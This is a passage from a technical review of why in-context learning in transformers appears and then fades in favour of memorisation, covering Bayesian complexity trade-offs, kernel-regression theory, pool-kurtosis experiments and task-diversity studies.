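The correlations in the last column are less independent than they look, because fitting the mixture to a network's output largely determines p. It is more impressive that three constants can describe a whole map. Fitting the weights separately, as Park and colleagues did, would take more than 900 numbers for many of these maps. All three constants are necessary. Without α, the formula predicts memorising much too early, and without β it penalises complexity too heavily. Wider MLPs memorised larger pools, and the fit captured this with a β that fell exponentially with width.

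In the token task, the time networks took to memorise did grow faster than linearly with M. But the networks trained on pools of 256 and 512 tasks required runs of 2 million and 10 million steps, and they moved towards memorising more slowly than predicted. The formula was therefore least accurate in the longest runs, which are the most important evidence on whether generalising can be permanent.

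The formula doesn't cover the start of training either. At t = 0 there is no evidence, so the penalty makes p almost zero, which would mean that an untrained network already generalises perfectly. Wurgaft and colleagues apply the formula only once the network's output is close to some mixture of the two predictors.

### Measuring complexity in the network's weights

Carroll and colleagues derive a similar trade-off from singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics for models in which many different weight settings produce the same function. They compare how much probability a Bayesian learner would give to the weights around each solution. After n samples, the log-odds in favour of memorising are approximately

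n × (loss_gen − loss_mem) − (λ_mem − λ_gen) log n,

where λ is the local learning coefficient. This is an effective number of parameters, and it is larger when the weights must be set more precisely to keep the loss low. In an ordinary statistical model λ is half the number of parameters, which gives the same (D/2) log n term that Cagnetta and Christensen use. Directions in which the weights can change without affecting the loss make λ smaller.

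The first term grows faster than the second as the number of samples increases, so a simple solution can be preferable at first and a more accurate, complex one later. Suppose that memorising has a loss 0.01 lower than generalising and a λ 50 higher. Generalising is then preferable up to about 54,500 samples. If a larger pool of tasks raises the difference in λ to 100, that limit rises to about 117,000.

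Carroll and colleagues tested this account on the regression transformers described earlier. They collected the outputs of all the models throughout training and looked for the main directions in which the outputs varied. One of these directions separated the memorising predictor from ridge regression, although they gave the method no information about either. Models with small pools moved straight towards memorising. As the pool grew, the paths bent further towards ridge regression before turning back. In runs of 150,000 steps, the error on new tasks was lowest at step 2,570 with 16 tasks, step 9,200 with 64 and step 29,700 with 256.

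The researchers estimated λ by letting each trained model's weights drift randomly around their final values and measuring the average increase in loss. For small pools, λ rose with the number of tasks. It passed the value for ridge regression at about the pool size where transience began, as the theory predicts.

But above 32 tasks, the estimate stopped rising. The theory requires the complexity of memorising to keep growing up to the threshold, which lay between 128 and 362 tasks. Carroll and colleagues suggest that these networks only partly implemented the memorising predictor. They also couldn't measure λ for memorising above the threshold, because no network reached that solution. When they tracked λ during training, it spiked for some pools around the time the model began to move away from ridge regression, but the spike was weak or absent for larger pools.

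### Where the accuracy advantage comes from when copying is enough

In regression, memorising clearly gives a lower loss. The advantage is less obvious in the character-labelling task, where copying the label from the prompt already gives the right answer. *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* examined this task with runs of up to 50 million steps and found that in-context learning faded when every prompt contained the answer. Chan and colleagues had not seen this because they stopped after 500,000 steps, before in-context learning peaked.

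The researchers suggest that attention always leaves a little weight on items other than the matching one, so copying has a small loss that stored labels can remove. A penalty on large weights preserved copying, which suggests that copying may still be the simpler solution. Penalising only the MLP or the image encoder also made copying fade less, but penalising only the attention weights did not.

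In-context learning peaked higher in wider networks and faded more slowly. To find out why, the researchers trained networks on data that could be solved only by copying or only by recall. Extra width consistently improved recall but not copying. They infer that the two solutions compete for space in a narrow network and that extra width reduces this competition. In the Markov-chain experiments, by contrast, extra width favoured memorising. A single complexity penalty that falls with width can describe the Markov-chain result but not the first result.

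The general solution may also survive in the weights after it stops determining the output. *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks* (2026) examined a regression transformer that had generalised and then memorised its pool of pretraining tasks. Removing the memorised information from its weights closed about half the gap between its performance on new tasks and its earlier best. This is consistent with a model that mixes the two solutions in changing proportions, but it doesn't show that those proportions follow the Bayesian formula.

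### Does memorising always win in the end?

Both Bayesian accounts imply that a network trained on any finite pool of tasks will eventually memorise them, but many trained networks show no sign of this. A falling learning rate could have prevented memorising in the longest runs of Raventós and colleagues, but it can't explain the threshold that Carroll and colleagues found, because they held the learning rate constant after the first 50,000 steps.

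Carroll and colleagues call this failure to switch to memorising "non-Bayesian pre-training", meaning that training does not move between solutions as a Bayesian learner would. Raventós and colleagues had described the resulting in-context learning as non-Bayesian because it does not use the pool of pretraining tasks as its prior.

Wurgaft and colleagues dispute the claim that, above the threshold, more training only brings a network closer to the generalising predictor, which is ridge regression in their experiments. Over 100,000 steps of training on 256 and 512 regression tasks, the network moved closer to both the generalising and the memorising predictor, but it approached the memorising one faster. Its relative distance from ridge regression therefore kept rising, and they expect it would eventually have moved away in absolute terms too.

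The measurements are consistent with those of Raventós and colleagues, who tracked only the distance from ridge regression, which fell in both studies. The disagreement is about what would happen later, and the evidence from Wurgaft and colleagues is mixed. At a constant learning rate, some networks levelled off before they had fully switched to memorising. Lowering the rate during training sometimes removed this plateau, the opposite of what one would expect if a falling rate helped networks keep generalising. The effect was fragile, though, since in regression it appeared when the rate rose for 500 steps before falling but not when it rose for 5,000.

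### Fitted constants and substitute measures

Cagnetta and Christensen object that the formula is phenomenological, meaning it describes the behaviour without deriving it from the data. It assumes a power law for the loss and a preference for low complexity, and fits the constants. Their own theory covers the same token data and has no fitted constants. Turnbull and Simon make a similar point about regression, where they obtain transience without fitting training curves.

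The formula applies to three kinds of data and describes most of the training run, which a pair of data scales doesn't do. But its constants change with the network and the training method, so predicting the threshold for a new kind of network requires training some networks of that kind first. The derivation is also loose in treating γ as a single constant, because γ contains the predictor's loss, which differs between the two predictors and changes with M.

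File size is also an imperfect measure of how hard a solution is for a transformer. In the three 16-dimensional settings of the item–label task, the compressed code for memorising was about the same size as the code for copying. The networks had a strong bias towards memorising small pools, which the formula failed to predict. Wurgaft and colleagues restored the good fit by multiplying the size of the copying code by five in these settings. Copying is apparently much harder for a transformer than its code size suggests.

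The local learning coefficient avoids this problem because it measures the network itself. But it requires a network that has already reached the solution, so researchers can't use it to predict how complex memorising a larger pool would be.

A more basic objection is that gradient descent does not sample weights from a Bayesian posterior. It follows a path from one starting point and can get stuck. Carroll and colleagues accept this and treat the Bayesian result as a guide to the rule that governs real training, which is unknown. Wurgaft and colleagues use α to allow for inefficient learning, but α can't account for a network that stops before it reaches the memorising predictor.

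### Relation to the kinetic hypothesis

The trade-off and the kinetic hypothesis overlap because a larger pool of tasks makes memorising both more complex and slower to learn. Wurgaft and colleagues say that their account explains why the two solutions compete, and that the kinetic account describes how the competition unfolds during training. The two accounts also focus on different stages. The relative speed at which the solutions are learned determines which forms first. The trade-off formula describes how long generalising lasts after that, including in regression, where Nguyen and Reddy's explanation of why it fades does not apply.

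Their predictions differ when an experiment changes only learning speed. Gibson and colleagues doubled their onset threshold by slowing the formation of the induction head, which changes neither ΔL nor the file sizes. The formula could match the new threshold only with new constants. It also gives one value of p for each pool size and training time, so it cannot explain why networks that differed only in their random starting weights ended up with different solutions.

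Nguyen and Reddy's noise-free item–label task is an even clearer test. Copying and memorising both solve it completely, so ΔL is essentially zero, and copying needs a far shorter program than a list of several thousand items. If complexity is measured by file size, the formula therefore predicts copying at these pool sizes, but the transformers memorised pools of well under 10,000 items. Copying may be complex for a transformer even though its code is short, but the evidence for that in this task is that attention learns to copy slowly, which the kinetic hypothesis already assumes.

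## Generalising as an early stage of memorising

Most explanations of why in-context learning appears and then fades involve two competing mechanisms. However, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, found that the strategy that replaces it combines recalling answers with using the prompt. In November 2026, Turnbull and Simon argued that one mechanism is enough. In their account, the model only learns the memorising predictor, but it learns the simple parts first, and these add up to something close to ridge regression, so the model generalises before it has finished memorising.

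### Kernel regression learns simple components first

Turnbull and Simon derive this from kernel regression. A fixed function K, the kernel, measures the similarity between a new input z and each training input, and the prediction is

f(z) = Σⱼ αⱼK(z, zⱼ),

where the zⱼ are the training inputs and the method chooses the numbers αⱼ to fit the training answers. Each input z is a whole prompt, written as one list of (d + 1)L + d numbers, or 152 numbers for d = 8 and L = 16.

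The kernel and the training data together determine a set of component functions, each with a strength λ (its eigenvalue). Any target is a weighted sum of these components. After training on n prompts, the method has learned roughly a fraction λ/(λ + ζ) of each component. If there is no penalty on the solution, the number ζ satisfies

Σ λ/(λ + ζ) = n,

where the sum runs over all the components. The fractions therefore add up to n, and the strongest components have the largest share. As n grows, ζ falls. A component is 10% learned when ζ is nine times its strength, and 90% learned when ζ has fallen to a ninth of it.

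For many common kernels, the strength falls steeply with a component's polynomial degree, so the method learns linear parts before quadratic ones, and so on. It does this without feature learning, so its representation of the input never changes. Neural networks that do learn features can follow the same order. Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting kernel regression learning curves from only raw data statistics*, trained three-layer networks on polynomial targets and found that the kernel's eigenvalues predicted how long each polynomial took to learn. Rende, Gerace and colleagues (2024), in *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers*, found a related order in language, with transformers learning interactions among a few tokens before interactions among many.

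### The memorising predictor as a polynomial

In the regression problem, the target of training is the memorising predictor, so the form of its low-degree parts matters. Its even-degree parts are zero, because reversing the sign of every number in a prompt leaves the task vector unchanged but reverses the sign of the answer.

The important quantity is the sum

S = Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ,

a multiple of the rough estimate of the task vector that linear attention uses. Each term multiplies an answer by an input, so S has degree 2, and multiplying it by the query gives degree 3. Every further factor of S adds two degrees.

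The amount of a component in the memorising predictor is the average of their product over the training prompts. The memorising predictor is the average answer given the prompt, so replacing it with the actual answers leaves this average unchanged and avoids the predictor's complicated exponential weights. The answer contributes one factor of the task vector and each S contributes another. A component with two factors of S therefore depends on averages of products of three task coordinates, and a component with k factors depends on averages of products of k + 1.

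| Degree | Main new component | New pool statistic |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The query alone | Mean |
| 3 | One factor of S | Covariance |
| 5 | Two factors of S | Skewness |
| 7 | Three factors of S | Kurtosis |

Skewness measures asymmetry. Kurtosis here means the fourth-order statistic minus its value for a normal distribution with the same covariance. For a single coordinate with mean 0 and variance 1, it is the average fourth power minus 3. A normal distribution's skewness, kurtosis and higher statistics of this kind (cumulants) are all zero, so its mean and covariance describe it completely.

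In the one-dimensional example used earlier, the pool is {−1, +1}, the noise variance is 0.25, and the prompt holds five examples with x = 1. If ȳ is the average of the five answers, the memorising estimate is tanh(20ȳ), which switches abruptly from −1 to +1 as ȳ passes zero. The straight line that best fits this curve on prompts from the pool is ȳ/1.05. For ȳ = 0.3 it gives 0.286, exactly the ridge estimate. The best cubic, 1.454ȳ − 0.403ȳ³, gives 0.425, and the memorising estimate itself is almost exactly 1. If the true task is 0.3, a learner does best by stopping at the straight line.

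The straight line corresponds to degree 3 in the full problem and the cubic to degree 7. The cubic term exists only because the pool has an excess kurtosis of 1 − 3 = −2. For a symmetric pool with variance 1 and zero excess kurtosis, the best cubic is the straight line.

Turnbull and Simon also prove an exact version of the relationship. Replacing the pool with a normal distribution that has the same mean and covariance turns the memorising predictor into ridge regression, adjusted to that mean and covariance. The two predictors therefore differ only because of the pool's higher-order statistics and because its mean and covariance differ slightly from those of the wide distribution.

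### What a learner that stops at degree 3 can do

Before it learns the useful degree-3 component, the kernel has to work through about L²d²/2 quadratic components, which are stronger but contribute nothing to the answer. Turnbull and Simon therefore estimate that it needs about

n = L²d²/2

prompts, or 8,192 for d = 8 and L = 16. The number of tasks does not appear in this estimate.

The degree-3 part gives only a rough estimate of the task. If the inputs have variance 1 in each coordinate and the noise is small, S averages Lw over prompts from a task w. But S also varies from prompt to prompt because the inputs do, so the best multiple to use is S/(L + d + 1) rather than S/L. On average, the estimate is then

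L/(L + d + 1) × w.

With d = 8 and L = 16, this recovers 64% of the task vector, and it takes 171 examples to recover 95%.

Linear attention has the same limitation, because it computes the same kind of function. The transformers trained by Raventós and colleagues matched ridge regression, which is far more accurate, so they must have learned more than the degree-3 part.

Part of what they need is at degree 5. One component there corrects for the particular inputs in the prompt, and it adds a further

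L(d + 1)/[(L + d + 1)(L + d + 3)]

of the task vector, or 21% in this case. Ridge regression contains this component too. But the kernel learns it after the degree-5 components that depend on skewness, which already pull it towards memorising. Turnbull and Simon conjecture that networks with feature learning often learn the helpful component earlier when the pool has little skewness. If so, a transformer that generalises has learned the parts of the memorising predictor that depend on the pool's mean and covariance, whatever their degree. Their kernel theory does not establish this for transformers.

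### Why a larger pool helps, and when a small one is enough

A random pool's skewness and kurtosis arise by chance from sampling, and each of their entries shrinks roughly as 1/√M, so with a hundred times as many tasks they are about a tenth as large. The pool's covariance also gets closer to that of the wide distribution. In Turnbull and Simon's account, these changes are why models trained on larger pools generalise better, and the number of tasks matters only through these statistics.

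A small pool should then work too, if its statistics are right. In one dimension, the three tasks −√3, 0 and √3 match a normal distribution up to the kurtosis if 0 is drawn four times as often as each of the others. Given five answers averaging 0.3, the memorising predictor for this pool returns almost exactly 0, but its best cubic approximation is still the ridge estimate of 0.286.

The pool must still cover every direction, which takes at least d + 1 tasks if its mean is zero. Unequal variances also cause errors on new tasks, as they do in linear attention.

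The theory gives no formula for the threshold, and its prediction for how the threshold grows with dimension depends on how kurtosis is measured. If kurtosis is summed over all combinations of coordinates, a random pool's kurtosis is roughly d²/√M. Keeping that fixed would require M to grow as d⁴, or 256-fold between d = 8 and d = 32, whereas Raventós and colleagues measured a roughly fourfold rise. If the sum is divided by the fourth power of a typical task vector's length, it is about 1/√M, and the threshold would not depend on d.

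### Tests without feature learning

Exact kernel regression becomes impractical beyond tens of thousands of prompts, so Turnbull and Simon mostly used random-feature networks. These are two-layer networks that keep a random first layer fixed and train only the output weights. With enough units, they behave like kernel regression.

One network was trained on eight tasks with d = 4 and L = 5. Between 10⁵ and 10⁶ prompts into training, its error on new tasks fell below the memorising predictor's as it learned the degree-3 component. The error was lowest when the network had fully learned this component, and rose after about 10⁷ prompts as it learned the degree-5 component. This reproduces transience in a model that cannot form new circuits.

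The formula L²d²/2 is a poor guide to the number of prompts actually needed. It gives only 200 for this case. Part of the gap comes from training by small steps instead of solving for the best weights directly. But even with weights solved for directly, at d = 4 and L = 4, the network needed about 4,000 prompts to beat the memorising predictor on new tasks, compared with 128 from the formula. It was still far less accurate than ridge regression.

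To test whether a small pool can be enough, Turnbull and Simon trained a network on four tasks with d = 3, adjusted to have mean zero and equal variance in every direction, which makes them the corners of a regular tetrahedron. With 96 examples per prompt, the network began to generalise after about 10⁶ prompts, came close to perfect accuracy on new tasks, and showed no sign of memorising after nearly 10⁹ prompts.

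This is evidence that d + 1 tasks can be enough, though from a single run. It does not show that a Gaussian-like pool prevents memorising, because a tetrahedron is strongly skewed and far from Gaussian. The long prompts help explain why the network kept generalising. With L = 96 and d = 3, the degree-3 part recovers about 96% of the task, so memorising could improve the training loss only slightly. Kernels also learn the higher-degree components extremely slowly.

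The researchers then varied the pool from 1 to 1,024 tasks, with d = 8 and L = 15. On new tasks, the network's error followed that of the memorising predictor up to 4 tasks, then fell towards that of ridge regression and levelled off at about 64 tasks. It never quite reached ridge regression's error, partly because of the limited prompt length. The curves resemble those of Raventós and colleagues, although this network has no attention or feature learning.

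The resemblance is weaker evidence than it looks. Turnbull and Simon stopped each run once the network came close to the best degree-3 solution, before it could memorise in the way that transformers do with up to 2⁶ tasks, because reaching degree 5 would have taken at least a hundred times as much data. The sweep shows how the quality of the degree-3 solution depends on the pool, but not which pools a fully trained model would memorise.

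Other work also suggests that attention is not essential. *MLPs Learn In-Context* (2024) reports that plain MLPs learn regression in context about as well as transformers given the same compute. However, *Context-Scaling versus Task-Scaling in In-Context Learning* (2024) finds that MLPs given the prompt as one long list improve with more pretraining tasks but not with longer prompts. This seems to conflict with the factor L/(L + d + 1), which rises with prompt length. A possible explanation is that longer prompts also require more training data, in proportion to L² by Turnbull and Simon's estimate, so an MLP with a fixed budget may never reach the better solution.

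### Changing the pool's kurtosis in transformers

The most informative test used full 12-layer transformers and kept the pool at 256 tasks, with d = 8 and L = 16. Raventós and colleagues changed a pool's statistics only by changing its size, whereas Turnbull and Simon first adjusted every pool to have exactly the mean and covariance of the wide distribution, then changed the statistics directly.

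The first pool consisted of ordinary random draws. For the other two, the researchers paired each of 128 vectors with its negative, which removes skewness and all other odd-order statistics, and then adjusted the vectors to change the kurtosis. At d = 8 there are 330 distinct fourth-order statistics, and the 128 vectors contain 1,024 adjustable numbers, which is enough to cancel those statistics.

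| Pool of 256 tasks | Total kurtosis | Behaviour during training |
|---|---|---|
| Random draws | 5.2 to 5.7 | Generalises, then memorises |
| Symmetric, reduced kurtosis | 2.39 | Generalises for longer, then memorises |
| Symmetric, no kurtosis | At most 0.002 | Generalises throughout |

The memorising predictors for the three pools had similar errors on new tasks, so the differences between the transformers reflect when they memorised, not how badly a memorising model does. The learning rate was constant, so a falling rate cannot explain why the third transformer kept generalising.

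The clearest comparison is between the two symmetric pools. The random pool also has skewness, so its earlier memorising could be due to skewness, kurtosis or both. Testing a symmetric pool with the random pool's full kurtosis would separate the two effects. The adjustment also slightly penalised sixth-order statistics, so the symmetric pools may differ in more than kurtosis.

"Throughout" means for 300,000 steps of 64 prompts each, or about 19 million prompts, which is less than a sixth of the data Raventós and colleagues used in their main experiments. The theory implies that the third transformer would eventually memorise, using statistics beyond the kurtosis.

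The result shows that the number of tasks alone cannot determine when a transformer memorises. A further test could compare the reduced pool of 256 tasks with a random pool of about 1,300, which would have the same total kurtosis because a random pool's kurtosis shrinks as 1/√M. If kurtosis sets the timing, transformers should begin to memorise both pools at about the same time, apart from the effect of the random pool's skewness. If the number of tasks also matters, they should memorise the larger pool later.

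### How well kernels represent transformers

Turnbull and Simon find the kernel's components with a method they have not proved, though they sketch a possible proof. The method treats the kernel as a function of the dot product between two prompts and assumes that each degree is much weaker than the one below it. The predicted components still closely matched those computed numerically for four kernels and pools of 1 to 256 tasks. The formulas for learning curves also worked well, except at d = 1.

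Many of the experiments used a kernel tailored to the problem. It is linear in the query and has no even-degree parts, so the learner avoids fitting many useless components. Turnbull and Simon expect ordinary kernels to behave the same way given more data. Feature learning may therefore be unnecessary in principle, but the tailored kernel gave the learner some of the structure that a network would have to discover.

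Kernels also memorise far too slowly to predict the timing in transformers. *Linearized two-layers neural networks in high dimension* (Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues, 2019) proved that, for inputs spread evenly over a sphere, kernel methods need roughly Nᵏ samples to fit a polynomial of degree k, where N is the number of values in each input. Prompts have more structure than such inputs, so the theorem gives only a rough scale. For the network with d = 4 and L = 5, N is 29 and N⁵ is about 20 million, close to where memorising began. In the transformer experiment, N is 152 and N⁵ is about 80 billion, yet the transformer had started to memorise the random pool within 19 million prompts.

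Feature learning probably accounts for much of this difference. In *Learning from higher-order correlations, efficiently*, Székely, Bardone and colleagues (2023) trained models to distinguish normally distributed inputs from inputs that differed only in higher-order statistics along one direction. Neural networks succeeded with a number of samples proportional to the square of the input dimension, while random-feature models did no better than guessing.

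The order of learning may carry over even if the timing does not. *Learning Beyond the Gaussian Data* (2026) reports that neural networks learn low-order statistics of their inputs before higher-order ones. *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity* (2022) notes that neither this pattern nor learning functions of increasing degree directly implies the other. The transformer experiment supports an order based on the pool's statistics, but it does not show that transformers build up the memorising predictor one polynomial degree at a time.

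The theory also covers only linear regression with normally distributed inputs. Normal task vectors simplify the argument, because a mean and a covariance then describe the wide distribution completely. Raventós and colleagues found the same threshold with tasks from a Laplace distribution, which has excess kurtosis. A pool without excess kurtosis would match that distribution less well, so the argument would have to depend on how closely the pool resembles the wide distribution, rather than a Gaussian. Turnbull and Simon believe that low-degree parts of the memorising predictor explain generalisation in other settings too, but they do not attempt to show it.

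### What other theories can make of the kurtosis result

A storage limit does not explain the result. All three pools have 256 tasks, but half the vectors in each symmetric pool are the negatives of the other half, so a network could encode that pool with 1,024 numbers instead of 2,048. Under the capacity hypothesis, the network should memorise the symmetric pools at least as readily as the random one, but it memorised them later or not at all.

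The trade-off formula of Wurgaft and colleagues has a similar problem if file size measures complexity, because a compressor that detected the mirror images would produce a shorter file for the symmetric pools. The formula could fit the result only if memorising had a smaller loss advantage for those pools, or if a different measure of complexity accounted for the pool's higher statistics.

The result is easier to reconcile with the kinetic hypothesis, which requires only that memorising becomes slower than generalising. Kurtosis could provide an early training signal for memorising, and removing it would slow memorising. Nguyen and Reddy found a comparable effect on generalising, where balancing the labels removed the signal that starts attention copying. However, they measured memorising time only as a function of pool size. The kurtosis result suggests that, at least in regression, a theory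 of memorising time must also include how the tasks are arranged.

The experiment therefore cannot show whether there is one mechanism or two. Separate circuits for generalising and memorising would produce the same curves if lower kurtosis slowed the memorising circuit. Interventions on the generalising solution are more useful. In kernel regression, the components compete only because their learned fractions must add up to n. Making the degree-3 component harder to learn would leave only slightly more for the higher-degree ones, because thousands of components share the total. But when Gibson and colleagues slowed the formation of the induction head in their Markov-chain transformer, networks memorised pools on which they would otherwise have generalised first. Such weak competition is unlikely to explain that result.

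Both experiments' conclusions could hold in their own settings, because the Markov-chain network needs an induction head, which forms abruptly, while regression has a low-degree solution that a model can approach gradually. To test whether the generalising and memorising solutions also compete in regression, an experiment could slow a transformer's learning of the generalising solution while keeping the pool of pretraining tasks fixed.

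## Which tasks are in the pool, and what counts as a different task

Turnbull and Simon's three pools each held 256 tasks, but transformers memorised two of them at different times and never memorised the third. The number of tasks also doesn't show whether they resemble the ones a model will meet later, or how much of the task space they were drawn from. Researchers can vary both in regression problems, but ordinary text is harder to study because nobody can list the tasks it contains.

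### When new tasks favour different directions

The linear-attention theory of Lu and colleagues assumes that new tasks come from the same distribution as the pool. Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues drop this assumption in *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning*. They draw the pool from a normal distribution that favours some directions and the new tasks from one that may favour others, then calculate the same model's error.

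The model misses a fraction q/(r + q) of a task's component in a given direction, where r is the pool's variance in that direction and q is the variance of the random error in the task estimate. The resulting error is proportional to the square of this fraction. With q = 0.5, the square is 0.06 where r = 1.6, 0.31 where r = 0.4, and 1 where the pool doesn't vary (r = 0).

The alignment measure averages these losses, giving more weight to directions in which the new tasks vary more. With unlimited training sequences, it equals

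misalignment = (1/d) tr[C q²(R + qI)⁻²],

where R describes how the pool's tasks vary, C is the covariance of the new tasks, and tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The full version also allows for a limited number of training sequences.

Suppose the pool's tasks have a variance of 1.6 in half of the directions (the strong ones) and 0.4 in the other half (the weak ones). The table shows the error beyond the noise, as a fraction of the signal in the new tasks, when prompts are very long and training sequences are unlimited.

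| Pool size | New tasks in strong directions only | New tasks in weak directions only | New tasks with the pool's mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| M = d/4 | 0.63 | 0.87 | 0.68 |
| M = d/2 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| M = 3d/4 | 0.13 | 0.37 | 0.18 |
| M = d | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With d/2 tasks, the model misses twice as much of a new task in the weak directions as in the strong ones. But every column reaches zero at M = d, because d random tasks cover all the directions, even if unevenly. So the threshold is still at M = d, whichever new tasks the model is tested on.

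Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues found the same independence in simulations where the pool's tasks varied in only half the directions. But some error remains on new tasks that use the other half, however many tasks the pool contains, so crossing the threshold doesn't guarantee low error.

With prompts of ordinary length, adding tasks can increase the error. Suppose L = 2d, the noise variance is 0.01, and a new task lies entirely in a direction that the pool never uses. The model can't recover any of that task. As the pool grows, the trained matrix makes more use of the other directions, which adds their random errors to the prediction. The error rises from about 1.01 with a very small pool, which is the same as always predicting zero, to about 1.23 with an unlimited pool.

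Drawing the pool from a different distribution than the new tasks can sometimes give a lower error. In the example in the table, a pool of d/2 tasks with the same mix as the new tasks gives an error of 0.40. If all d/2 tasks lie in the strong directions, they cover those directions completely and the error is only 0.20. With d tasks, the pool with the same mix is better, because its error falls to zero while the error of the pool limited to strong directions stays at 0.20. Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues found a similar pattern when the variances fell gradually from one direction to the next. Concentrating a small pool on the strongest directions helped, but the benefit shrank as the pool grew.

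They also tested the measure on a two-layer transformer with softmax attention and MLPs, at d = 20. At each pool size, they compared the measure with the transformer's errors on many distributions of new tasks. The average rank correlation was 0.99, but a simpler measure that compares the two distributions and ignores the pool's size reached 0.96. These results are good evidence that alignment matters for transformers, but they don't show whether transformers have a transition at M = d.

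### Training on part of the task space

Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, varied the region that the training tasks came from. Every task vector had length 1, so each task was a point on a sphere. The training tasks came from a cap, the set of all points within an angle φ of a fixed centre. The cap covers half the sphere when φ is 90° and all of it when φ is 180°.

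They trained 12 GPT-2-style transformers on caps from 15° to 180°, with d = 10, 50 examples per prompt and no noise. Each prompt had a freshly drawn task, so the pool was effectively unlimited. They tested every model on tasks at many angles from the centre, including tasks almost opposite it.

Models trained on caps narrower than about 120° solved new tasks inside the cap but did worse outside it. Models trained on caps of about 120° or wider were about equally accurate over the whole sphere. The best predictor for a 120° cap would be less accurate outside it, because it considers only tasks inside the cap. For a task 175° from the centre, the nearest task in the cap is 55° away, and predicting with that task would leave 85% of the signal unexplained. As in the experiments of Raventós and colleagues, the models solved tasks outside the cap only because they had departed from the best predictor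 for their training data.

In ten dimensions, most points on a sphere lie close to 90° from any given centre, so training on a 120° cap leaves out only about 6% of the surface. In three dimensions, it leaves out 25%. Goddard and colleagues found the transition near 120° in both cases, which suggests that it depends on the angle rather than the share of the sphere covered in training.

Networks with 2, 3 and 10 layers had the same threshold. Adding noise with a variance of 0.25 moved it to about 135°, and so did replacing the numerical answers with two classes. Each shift was only one step, since the caps differed by 15°. Nonlinear tasks produced a larger change. When each task was a small neural network with 12 weights, the threshold was about 60° if the researchers drew all the weights from one sphere, and about 135° if they used a separate sphere for each layer. The angle depends on how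 one describes the tasks, so it isn't a universal measure of diversity.

To find out how the region and the number of tasks interact, the researchers trained another 480 models on fixed pools of 4 to 2,048 tasks, drawn from caps of every size. These models fell into three groups:

- With too few tasks, they failed on new tasks both inside and outside the cap.
- With many tasks from a narrow cap, they solved new tasks only inside it.
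- With many tasks from a wide cap, they solved new tasks over the whole sphere.

There is therefore still a threshold in M, but its position depends on the width of the cap. Models needed more training tasks to solve new tasks inside a wide cap than inside a narrow one, perhaps because the same number of tasks is spread more thinly over a wide cap. Models trained on narrow caps did not learn to solve tasks from the rest of the sphere, even with the largest pool.

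These thresholds are not comparable with the threshold of 2¹⁴ tasks that Raventós and colleagues measured at d = 8. Goddard and colleagues counted a model as generalising if its rescaled error was below 0.01 after a single run of about 7.4 million prompts. They did not test whether more data would push the models back towards memorising.

All the tasks on the sphere are linear functions, so a model can solve the unfamiliar ones with a method it already uses. New types of function may be harder. In *Can In-context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-distribution Tasks?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) report that a GPT-2 model had difficulty learning types of function that were not in its training data. It behaved as though it were choosing a type from pretraining and fitting it to the examples.

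### Diversity as a set of subspaces

In *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning*, Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2026) divide the training tasks into groups. The tasks in each group vary only within a subspace (a limited set of directions). The groups share some directions, and diversity is the number of directions they do not share. The comparison without diversity uses a single normal distribution that varies equally in all of these directions.

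In this theory, diversity shortens the plateau at the start of training. With two equally common groups, the shared directions have twice the variance of the others because both groups contribute to them. Linear attention that starts with small weights learns the shared directions first. This also increases a weight that multiplies the whole output, and the model then learns the remaining directions much faster.

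If s directions are shared and u belong to only one group, the length of the plateau relative to training without diversity is roughly

(1 + κ)/(1 + √κ), with κ = s/(s + u/2).

With four shared directions and eight others, κ is 0.5 and the plateau is about 12% shorter. The largest possible reduction is about 17%, which occurs with roughly one shared direction for every ten others. The plateau is no shorter if the groups share all their directions or none. The derivation assumes a particular relationship between the growth of the two kinds of direction, but the predicted times closely matched simulations of the model.

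This calculation depends only on the overall variance in each direction. A single normal distribution with twice the variance in the shared directions would therefore give the same saving, so the saving comes from uneven variance and doesn't require separate groups.

Kwon and colleagues meant the theory to explain an experiment by Kim and colleagues (2025), in which training on several types of function at once shortened the plateau. Kirsch and colleagues had found that larger pools of scrambled MNIST tasks lengthened it. The findings are compatible because the two experiments varied different kinds of diversity. Several types of function can share structure that a model learns once, whereas adding more tasks of one type mainly makes the pool harder to memorise.

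The second result is that trained linear attention, given very long prompts, solves any new task that combines the training directions, even if the task belongs to none of the groups. If the new tasks vary in directions tilted at an angle θ from all the training directions, the model loses a fraction sin²θ of the signal, which is 25% at 30° and everything at 90°. GPT-2-style transformers trained on two groups, each with five directions out of 20, followed the same pattern. Another transformer, trained on prompts that each used a multiple of one of three cosine functions, also handled combinations of the three.

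Neither result has a threshold in M, because every prompt has a freshly drawn task vector. For linear attention with a finite pool, the calculation by Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues implies a threshold at about the number of directions the groups together cover. With two groups of five directions, that would be about 10 tasks, even though d is 20.

Kwon and colleagues suggest that models which seem to generalise beyond their training distribution are solving tasks within the span of the training tasks. This can't explain the 120° threshold. Even a 15° cap contains tasks that span all ten dimensions, so if that were enough, every model Goddard and colleagues trained would have solved tasks over the whole sphere. The results may differ because linear attention, which Kwon and colleagues analyse, can't learn the specialised predictors available to a transformer. A transformer also gains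 more from specialising on a narrow cap, where all the tasks point in roughly the same direction, than it would in the subspace theory's setting, where each task is as likely as its opposite.

### Counting tasks in text

Theories of language models often assume that each document comes from a hidden task. *Beyond the Prompt in Large Language Models* (2026), for example, represents the task as an unobserved variable whose distribution is inaccessible. This assumption is enough for proofs, but it provides no way to count the tasks in a real corpus.

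The number of tasks depends on how one divides up the text. *Learning Dynamics of Meta-Learning in Small Model Pretraining* (2025) turns plain text into tasks by choosing 32 words, masking them in sentences, and training a model to work out which word belongs in each gap. With 1,000 candidate words, one could count 1,000 tasks, one for each word, or about 10⁶⁰, one for each possible set of 32. Many of those sets overlap, so they are not really separate tasks. Relatedly, *Contrast Matters* (2026) notes that similarity between real language examples is a matter of degree.

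Task counts are also harder to interpret when some tasks appear more often than others. If half the documents came from ten tasks and the other half from a million, neither number would describe the pool's diversity well.

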